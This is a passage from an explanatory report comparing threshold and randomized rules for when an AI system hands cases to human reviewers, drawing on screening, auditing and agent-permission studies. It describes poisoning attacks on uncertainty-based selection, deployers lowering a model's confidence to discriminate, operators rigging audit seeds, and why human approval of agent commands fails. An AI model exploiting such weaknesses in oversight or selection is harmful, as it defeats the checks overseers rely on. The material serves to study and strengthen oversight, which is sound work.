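| Lowest probability for the top class | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Choosing at random cut the attack's success by about half to two-thirds. Random choice still picks altered images in proportion to their share of the pool, so an attacker who can add ten times as many may do just as well. The attack also needs access to the model. When the researchers prepared the images with a different model, uncertainty-based rules chose few of them, and the attack did about as well as under random choice. Keeping the model private may therefore protect the training data as well as randomizing does.

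Zhi and colleagues suggest randomizing or combining selection rules but do not test this. Miller, Hu and colleagues had already run such a test in *Adversarial Learning* (2017), using a classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 6s. At each step, the attacker added one misleading image on the classifier's current boundary. Always asking about the most uncertain image went from the best rule to the worst when the attack was added. Choosing uniformly at random worked well under attack but poorly otherwise.

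The researchers also tried a mixed rule for selecting which image to ask about. With probability p, it selected the image expected to improve the classifier most, and otherwise the most uncertain one. When p was 75%, the error rate fell quickly and steadily under attack. Without an attack, the rule performed similarly for all the values of p they tried.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a later review, attributes the benefit of this defense to its randomness, but some of the benefit may come from the second way of choosing images. A deterministic rule that always asked about the image with the largest expected improvement also reduced errors quickly at first under attack, although it ended with a worse classifier. This rule tended to avoid the attacker's images because the attacker had chosen ones with a low expected improvement. An attacker who knew about the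 mixed rule might have added different images.

### When the deployer fakes uncertainty

A company that runs an AI system can abuse deferral without changing any inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. The lender trains its model to be unsure about them and sends them into a slow review process, so regulators see few outright rejections.

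A company can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group without reducing the model's overall accuracy. In one experiment, researchers did this to a loan model for people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after, so an audit of accuracy alone would not detect it.

An auditor can detect the change by checking the model's calibration on reference cases with known answers, because the model is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and it was 11 points in the confidence range the company had targeted.

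The company may not want to reveal its model, and the auditor cannot just trust the company's confidence figures. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The company commits to one model, then proves that this model produced the confidence figures and that every gap is below a public limit, while the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

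The proof takes about 0.4 seconds per reference case for the loan model, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a larger model that estimates age from photographs, it takes an estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000. Failing the test does not prove dishonesty, since models can be badly calibrated by accident.

A minimum ask probability would not stop this abuse, because the harm comes from too many requests. A randomized rule could even let the company blame an unlucky draw, unless outsiders can check the draws, as they can in Colorado's election audits.

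The calibration test works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. In the loan experiment, the group made up about 2% of cases, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 22 of its members. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group can include more of its members in the reference cases.

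## Can overseers predict and explain when the AI will ask?

Overseers can predict whether a threshold rule will send a particular case to a human only if they can see the case's score and know the threshold. With a flat randomized rule, they can predict the share of cases that will be sent without knowing anything about the cases. A manager who hires reviewers mostly needs to predict the workload, while a clerk who wants to know which refunds nobody will check needs to predict individual cases.

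### Predicting the workload

In the running example, an AI following a flat 5% rule makes between 457 and 543 requests on 95% of days, since the standard deviation is about 22. Enough staff for 570 reviews would suffice on all but about one day in a thousand. In small operations, the number of requests varies more relative to the average. With 200 cases a day, the average is 10 requests and the standard deviation is about 3.

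Under a threshold rule, the workload depends on the cases. Suppose the number of medium-risk cases doubles to 1,800 and low-risk cases fall to 8,100:

| Rule | Requests per day, before and after | Chance that a medium-risk case goes to a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold just below 10% | 1,000 → 1,900 | 100% → 100% |
| 500 highest scores, with random tie-breaking | 500 → 500 | 44% → 22% |
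| Probability equal to the chance of error | 230 → 311 | 10% → 10% |
| Flat 5% | 500 → 500 | 5% → 5% |

A fixed threshold treats each case as before but nearly doubles the workload. Reviewing the 500 highest scores keeps the workload constant, but a medium-risk customer's chance of review halves because other people's cases have become harder. Only the flat rule keeps both the workload and that customer's chance of review the same, because it ignores risk.

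*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured a jump of this kind in a program that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It counted the patients whose scores would trigger an alert at a fixed threshold. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, this was 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it was 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. Alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays, reports that a newer version still produced many alerts and that results varied widely between institutions.

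The workload can also change even if the patients stay the same. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) applied one cutoff to breast X-rays from three types of machine. The AI flagged 5.0% of the images from a Philips machine and 23.5% of those from a Siemens machine, so a clinic that switched from the Philips machine to the Siemens one could see almost five times as many flagged images. Setting a separate cutoff for each machine reduced the overall share of images flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. Smaller changes to equipment might matter too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that settings differed across 498 UK systems and that software versions changed over time, but it did not measure the effect on any AI.

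Old data can be a poor guide to reviewers' workload. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran an AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. With thresholds based on historical data, it recommended further tests for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another, more than the researchers wanted. After about two weeks they adjusted the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. An operator can test a threshold rule the same way for a few weeks before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

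A steady workload is not always a good sign, however. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share of alerts partly to hospitals canceling planned surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards. If staff had checked a random 9.4% of patients, daily checks would have fallen from 953 to about 620 just as the average patient became sicker. An operator using a threshold rule would at least see requests jump and know that something had changed, while an operator using a flat rule would find out only when reviewers started finding more errors.

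### Predicting a single case

A supervisor who can see the scores can detect a fault in a threshold rule from a single case in which the score is above the threshold but the AI doesn't ask. Faults in a randomized rule take longer to find. If an AI that should ask at random in 5% of cases has stopped asking altogether, the supervisor has to see 59 cases in a row without a request before the chance of a working rule producing such a run drops below 5%.

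Many people who work with an AI never see its scores and have to learn from experience how it behaves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn when an AI makes mistakes. In its game, an AI called Marvin says whether each object on an assembly line is defective. The player can accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing, so accepting pays on average only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers chose at random what counted as defective, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin fails.

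Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as failing on small circles. One player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and only later realized that color did not matter. Simple patterns led to higher scores than complicated ones, and scores generally fell as the number of visible features per object increased.

The researchers then made the mistakes less regular. They tested 25 paid online workers in each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. In three conditions, Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the pattern and never on other objects. In a fourth, it failed on 85% of the objects that fit and 15% of those that did not. In the first three conditions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time and approached 100%, although learning was harder when the mistakes were less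 regular. In the fourth, that share hardly rose and stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin was wrong on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, accepting its answer there earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so workers had much less to gain from learning the pattern.

The experiment varied Marvin's errors, and Marvin never asked for help. A reviewer who receives a request does not need to have predicted it, so the result is more relevant to people who need to know which cases an AI will decide alone. It suggests that they could learn from experience that the AI usually asks about damaged goods, but might find this harder if it also asked about a random share of everything else. An operator can tell them about the random share, whereas Bansal and colleagues did not tell participants about the random share of Marvin's errors.

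A deterministic pattern can also be hard to learn. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues paired experienced players of the video game StarCraft 2 with AI helpers that failed in specific situations. One helper failed whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The researchers found no significant evidence that players came to understand their helper just by using it. Some players described it as scared of big enemies. After players received explanations with replays of the helper's actions, they understood it better and got better results, and some moved their own units to avoid triggering the failure.

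Explanations do not always improve results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham et al., 2025) found that teaching people a language model's failure patterns helped them anticipate its errors, but did not show that it made people and model together more accurate. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that descriptions of an AI's weaknesses can help, depending on how obvious the failures already are and whether people can correct them.

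Recent work has not settled whether regular patterns are better. In an experiment with 577 people, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. It left the effect of easily learned patterns to future work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

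An operator who wants clerks to be able to predict when the AI will ask can base the rule on something the clerks can see. "The AI asks about every refund above $200 and a random 5% of the rest" is easy to understand. But a refund's amount is probably a worse guide to errors than a good score, so this rule would catch fewer errors with the same number of reviews.

### Cases that a person cannot tell apart

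A threshold rule looks random to a clerk who cannot see the scores. If 8% of the refunds that look alike to the clerk score above the threshold, the clerk can only predict that each has an 8% chance of going to a human.

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) show in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that this limit on what people can see affects which AI is best to work with. In their model, a person either handles a case or hands it to a machine, which then acts without review. The person and the machine have access to different features of the case. With a shopping agent, for example, the person knows how urgently they need an item, and the agent has the market prices.

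In one of their examples, the person can see only which row a case is in, and the machine can see only the column. All 16 combinations are equally likely, and each number is the correct action for that combination:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the squared distance from the correct action. The person can get zero loss in row 3 by always choosing 40. In each of the other rows, the person's best choice is the row's average, 12, which gives an average loss of 272.

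A machine designed to work alone would choose the average of each column (14, 12, 40 and 10). The person does better by handing it only rows 1, 2 and 4, which gives the two together an average loss of 54.5. But the machine's averages still include row 3, which it never receives. A machine that averages only the other three rows would choose about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0. The person would hand it the same rows, and the average loss would fall to 5.3. Working alone, this machine would do worse than the first, with an average loss of 268 instead of 202.

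The person cannot tell which cases in a row suit the machine, so they have to hand over the whole row or none of it. The best machine therefore does well on the rows it will receive, even if it does badly on the others. Finding the best set of rows to hand over is NP-hard in general. A designer can instead keep retraining the machine on the cases people hand to it. This can settle on a machine that is not the best, though in simulations it came close when there were many features.

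When an AI hands cases to people, the roles are reversed, and Greenwood and colleagues point out that their results would then concern how to train the human. Under a threshold rule, reviewers should practice mainly on the kinds of cases the AI sends. If the operator adds random checks, reviewers also need to be good at ordinary cases.

### Telling the reviewer that the AI deferred

What the AI tells a reviewer about a request can change the reviewer's answer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The AI deferred when its score fell in a middle band, which covered about 1% of images. The researchers chose 80 deferred images, half of which the AI had classified correctly, and asked 198 people whether each one showed an animal. Each person saw 20 images with no message, 20 with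 a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that people told of the deferral expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When people saw a wrong prediction without being told that the AI had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% under the other messages. The researchers doubt that these exact effects would hold for other tasks or for reviewers with more expertise.

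A medical study had a less encouraging result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were short of breath. The AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, since a patient could have more than one. For one group of clinicians, they hid the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

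| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions prevented unneeded treatments but not missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so the order could explain some of the difference.

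In the wildlife study, the AI either showed its whole answer or hid it. The clinicians saw the AI's predictions for some conditions and not others, so they could more easily infer something from a missing one. An operator should therefore test a deferral message on the actual task before relying on it.

The right message to reviewers also depends on the rule. "The AI deferred" correctly suggests a difficult case under a threshold rule, but it would be misleading for a flat random check, because the AI may be very confident. A system that uses both rules could tell reviewers why it sent each case, although this might affect how carefully they review it.

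### Giving reasons to the person affected

Suppose a customer asks why their refund had to wait for a human review. Under a threshold rule, the operator might answer that the AI estimated a 12% chance of error and that staff check everything above 10%. If the customer then asks where the 12% came from, the operator may have no short answer if the score comes from a large neural network. With a flat random check, the operator can say that staff check one refund in twenty and that this one was picked at random. That explanation is complete and does not suggest the customer did anything suspicious.

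When the AI wrongly denies a refund without human review, the customer is harder to satisfy. Under a threshold rule, the operator can point to the low score, and the customer can dispute the facts behind it. Under a flat random rule, the operator can only show that the customer had the same chance of review as everyone else. If the probability of review rises with the score, the operator has to explain both the score and the random draw. Letting customers request a review would help under any of these rules.

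### Repeating a decision and proving that a draw was fair

To repeat a threshold decision, an auditor needs the original input, the same software version and the threshold in force then. This is fairly easy with a system like the breast-screening AI in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence*, which always gives the same output for the same images. The researchers also fixed its software version before the study. Repeating a decision is harder when a language model supplies the score, because its stated confidence can change between runs. The operator should therefore record the score and the threshold when the AI makes each decision.

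A random draw can be easier to repeat than a score. The draws can come from a seed, as in Colorado's election audits:

1. The operator fixes the list of cases and the probability of review for each one.
2. Someone outside the operator's control then supplies a random seed.
3. A program combines the seed with each case's number and turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. It does this with a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
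4. The program sends the case to a human if this value is below the case's probability of review.
5. The operator publishes the seed after all the decisions are final, so that the AI cannot predict its reviews.

Anyone who knows a case's number and probability can then repeat its draw.

An operator who could choose the seed could try many until one left out the cases it didn't want checked. Keeping 100 particular cases out of a 5% random check would take about 170 attempts on average, which a computer can make almost instantly. An operator who saw the seed before fixing the list could instead renumber the cases to avoid the check.

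If an operator decides cases as they arrive and cannot wait for a complete list, an independent overseer can choose the seed, keep it secret and make each draw. Each morning, the overseer publishes a hash of that day's seed. The hash does not reveal the seed, but it lets anyone confirm later that the seed has not changed. The operator must also use case numbers that it can't alter, such as order numbers.

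This record proves that the draws matched the stated probabilities. If the probabilities depend on a score, an auditor still has to check the score. With a flat 5% rule, customers can check their own draws using only the seed and an order number.

Without a seed, an auditor can check only the totals. If the operator secretly removed ten cases from the day's 500 reviews, the total would fall to 490, which is well within normal variation.

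## Do people review less carefully depending on how cases are chosen?

People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and the rule for asking determines how rare errors are among the cases reviewers see. In the running example, a threshold with random tie-breaking sends reviewers 500 cases containing 90 errors, or 18%. Flat random checks send them 500 cases containing 11 or 12 errors, or 2.3%. If ten reviewers share the work, each sees nine errors a day with the threshold and about one with flat random checks. If the AI improved to one error in 1,000 cases, a reviewer doing flat random checks would see an error about once every 20 days.

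### How often people miss rare targets

Psychologists call this tendency the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among other objects. They told participants how common tools would be and warned them not to answer "no tool" automatically.

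In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. Six of the hospital's radiologists later read all 100 in a single session.

| Experiment | Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50%, 1% | 7%, 30% |
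| Fleck and Mitroff | 50%, 10%, 2% | 10%, 19%, 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with a key to reverse the last answer | 50%, 10%, 2% | 4%, 10%, 10% |
| Evans and colleagues | 50%, about 1% | 12%, 30% |

Letting people reverse an answer removed most of the extra misses, so they had often noticed the tool but answered too fast. This may not work for harder tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which neither correcting nor confirming answers reduced the effect in difficult searches.

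The radiologists knew during the single session that they were in a study, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. But all six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, which suggests that those cancers were visible. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

The rarity of each type of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a threshold rule sends reviewers many refunds with wrong amounts but very few with forged receipts, they might therefore still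 be poor at spotting the forgeries.

### Why rarity changes people's answers

When targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift toward answering "nothing there" but no significant change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

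Some of this shift is reasonable. Suppose half of all wrongly decided refunds lack a receipt, compared with 5% of correctly decided ones. In a queue where 18% of cases are errors, a refund without a receipt has a 69% chance of being an error. In a second queue where 2.3% are errors, the chance is 19%. A reviewer who approves such refunds in the second queue will usually be right, but will miss every error whose only sign is a missing receipt.

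People also miss targets because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to drifting attention. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for aviation security, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to find fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the European Union lets screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time.

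### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled test of these permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were joining a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. An automated check that Anthropic sells as part of the product blocked 89% of the same commands.

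| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Human review and the automated check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance stayed the same throughout.

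The decline fits the prevalence effect, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another, but it also fits tiredness. If testers who clicked quickly reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, that could also explain part of the decline. People missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so most of the problem was there from the start. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose.

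Anthropic was testing its own product. The study shows that frequent prompts can produce very poor review. It did not vary the ask rate or the rule for choosing which commands to ask about, so it does not show that a threshold or a random draw would have produced better review. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and the company said the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

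### What missed errors cost under each rule

The table shows what happens to the running example when reviewers miss errors. The second row uses miss rates of 19% for the threshold queue and 31% for flat random checks, which Fleck and Mitroff found at the closest prevalence they tested. The third row uses the average result for the permission prompts.

| Reviewers | Errors caught: threshold with tie-breaking | Errors caught: flat random | Error rate estimated from flat random checks |
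|---|---|---|---|
| Miss nothing | 90 | 11.5 | 2.3% |
| Miss 19% and 31% | 73 | 7.9 | 1.6% |
| Miss 86% under both rules | 12 | 1.6 | 0.3% |

A threshold catches about eight times as many errors as random checks, and the prevalence effect raises this to about nine times. If reviewers are as careless as the testers, a threshold catches about as many errors as random checks by perfect reviewers, so carelessness cancels the benefit of ranking the cases.

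When reviewers miss errors, they lower the estimated error rate. This matters more for random checks, because their main purpose is to measure that rate. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for cases that nobody reviewed, but not for missed errors, which still count as correct answers.

False alarms raise the estimate. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct answers, they add about five false errors to the eight real ones they find, and the estimate rises from 1.6% to 2.6%. That is close to the true rate of 2.3% only because the false alarms happen to roughly offset the missed errors.

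### Planting known errors

An operator can make errors more common in the queue by adding test cases with known errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students searching images for letters. In one experiment, the researchers mixed 50 images containing a planted target with 150 ordinary images, a fifth of which had a target. Students found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary images, compared with 68.7% without the planted ones, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

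The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for two letters and only one of them appeared in the planted images, they got no better at finding the other. An operator who plants refunds with wrong amounts should not expect reviewers to get better at finding forged receipts.

Other results are less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one helped. That remedy, bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer, also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe compared two readers per image with one reader who also received enough planted targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. The planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, but did not clearly make readers better at telling images with targets from those without.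 In the first of their two experiments, the planted targets also increased the time readers took to dismiss an image from 14 seconds to 23.

Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people received feedback after every case, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted errors alone makes errors seem common instead. Becker and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback, although planting errors helped even without it.

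Many airports already use planted test cases. Their systems add X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of a small share of passengers' bags. Screeners who flag an item learn at once whether it was planted. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the method compared with airports that had not.

Planted cases also measure how well each person reviews. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport, where 2.9% of bags contained one. Screeners who found more planted items also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Separating strong performers from weak ones with modest reliability took about 100 planted images per screener, and almost twice as many later, when most screeners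 had high scores. A refund reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, 3% of them planted, would need 67 working days to see 100 planted cases.

An operator who has measured how often reviewers miss errors can correct the error rate found in random checks. If reviewers find 69 of 100 planted errors and the observed error rate is 1.6%, the corrected rate is 1.6% divided by 0.69, or 2.3%. Because 100 planted errors give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, the corrected rate could be from about 2.0% to 2.6%. The random selection of cases for review adds further uncertainty.

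The correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Buser and colleagues found that screeners did better on planted images than in the smuggling tests, where they caught 79% of the items. Part of the reason may be that some planted images look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one in six planted images, but estimated that removing the main kind of flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. An operator can avoid some of this problem by planting errors that the AI really made in the past.

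Planting errors is an inefficient way to catch more real ones. Raising the share of errors in 500 flat random checks from 2.3% to 10% takes about 43 planted cases a day. If that cuts the miss rate from 31% to 19%, reviewers catch 1.4 more real errors. Using the same 43 reviews on medium-risk cases would catch about 3.5. The better reason to plant errors is to measure how many errors reviewers miss.

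### Asking fewer and larger questions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may read a plan more carefully because it covers many steps and comes up less often. But these figures alone do not show that they do, because people may also reject plans for reasons of taste, and most commands probably deserve approval.

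Too many questions can also lead people to turn them off. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Asking about more cases can reduce how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers in the running example see all 1,000 high-risk and medium-risk cases, which contain 140 errors, and miss 19% of them. Adding 1,000 low-risk cases doubles the work and brings in ten more errors. If the longer, duller queue raises the miss rate above about 24%, reviewers catch fewer errors than before.

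Raising a threshold and lowering a flat random rate both reduce the number of requests, but only raising the threshold makes errors more common among them. If an agent asked about a random 5% of its commands, its user would see far fewer prompts, but each would be as likely to be harmless as before.

### Should reviewers know why they received a case?

In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people did slightly better when they knew that the AI had deferred. On a random check, telling reviewers why the case was chosen can defeat the purpose, which is to find out whether the AI's confidence is justified. A reviewer who knows that the AI was confident will need stronger evidence to disagree.

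A warning to stay alert is unlikely to fix this. Fleck and Mitroff's participants had such a warning and still missed 31% of the rarest targets. A safer method is to hide why a case was chosen until the reviewer has answered, then reveal it and let the reviewer change the answer. The operator can use the first answer to measure the error rate and the second to decide the case.

Hiding why a case was chosen works only if flagged cases and random checks share a queue. Suppose reviewers receive 400 flagged cases, 80 of which contain errors, and 100 random checks of low-risk cases, one of which contains an error. In separate queues, the error rates are 20% and 1%. In a single unlabeled queue, the rate is about 16%, so reviewers have more reason to look closely at every case. The operator still has to record which cases were random checks, because the two kinds need different weights.

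A shared queue may also produce more false alarms on the random checks. Each low-risk case in this example has a 1 in 90 chance of review, so one false alarm adds 90 errors to the estimate for that group and doubles it. Reviewers report so few errors in random checks that a second reviewer can recheck all of them with little extra work.

Separate queues make it easier to plant extra errors among the random checks and to keep reviewers' shifts on those checks short. An operator could compare separate queues with a single mixed queue by planting the same errors in both and counting how many the reviewers find.

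## How do the rules perform in medical screening and in AI agents?

Most handoffs that researchers have measured use a threshold rule or leave the choice to the model's judgment. Researchers seldom compare these methods with a random rule that asks equally often. The clearest comparison comes from a study of computer-use agents, where handing over uncertain tasks raised the share of tasks solved by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with handing over random ones at equal cost. The agents handed tasks to a stronger AI, not a person.

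### One reader or two in breast screening

The largest trial of an AI-based asking rule took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. Under a threshold rule, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

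The final results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The workload figures cover the first 80,033 women and come from *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues).

| | AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
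| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings per 1,000 women | 1,159 | 2,080 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last round. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim.

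The threshold explains the 44% fall in readings but not the higher detection rate, because giving a second reader to a tenth of examinations should not find more cancers than giving one to all of them. The extra detection probably came from other help. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk scores, and the program marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 to 10. The radiologists also had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

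No group in the trial received second readings at random, but earlier data allow a rough estimate of how many cancers random second readings would find. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 18 among 40,000 women. A second reader for a random tenth of examinations would find about two of these. In retrospective studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the cancers that only a second reader catches follow the same pattern, second readings of the examinations with that score would find about 16 of the 18.

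That assumption may be too optimistic, because a cancer that one radiologist misses may also get a lower AI score. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 949 cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening. The AI gave 69 of them a score below 10, and 21 of those 69 had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. If one radiologist had read each examination alone, about half of the 21, or 1% of all the cancers found, would have been missed.

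A threshold can also increase human review instead of reducing it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set value, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. The study compared this rule with conventional double reading, but not with sending randomly chosen examinations to the meeting.

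### Letting the AI decide some cases alone

Two earlier retrospective studies simulated an AI that decides some examinations without a radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) tested decision referral, in which the AI clears examinations that score below a low threshold, flags those above a high threshold and refers the rest to a radiologist. On data from outside the development sites, the AI decided 63% of examinations. The AI and radiologist together detected 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1 percentage point more of the healthy women.

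The study's results show that ranking helped, even without a separate random arm. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, so randomly dividing examinations between them would give an accuracy between the two. Decision referral was at least 2.6 and 1 points better than the radiologist, and therefore than any such random division.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a form of learning to defer. CoDoC uses past cases to find the ranges of AI scores in which clinicians are more accurate than the AI, and defers to them in those ranges. Compared with ordinary double reading of UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

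German screening sites have since used a more cautious version of decision referral, in which radiologists keep the final decision. The software labels some examinations as normal and warns radiologists when they have cleared a very suspicious one. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the analysis could not fully correct for. The software used thresholds to label examinations, and the study did not test a randomized rule.

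### Coding agents that have to notice a gap

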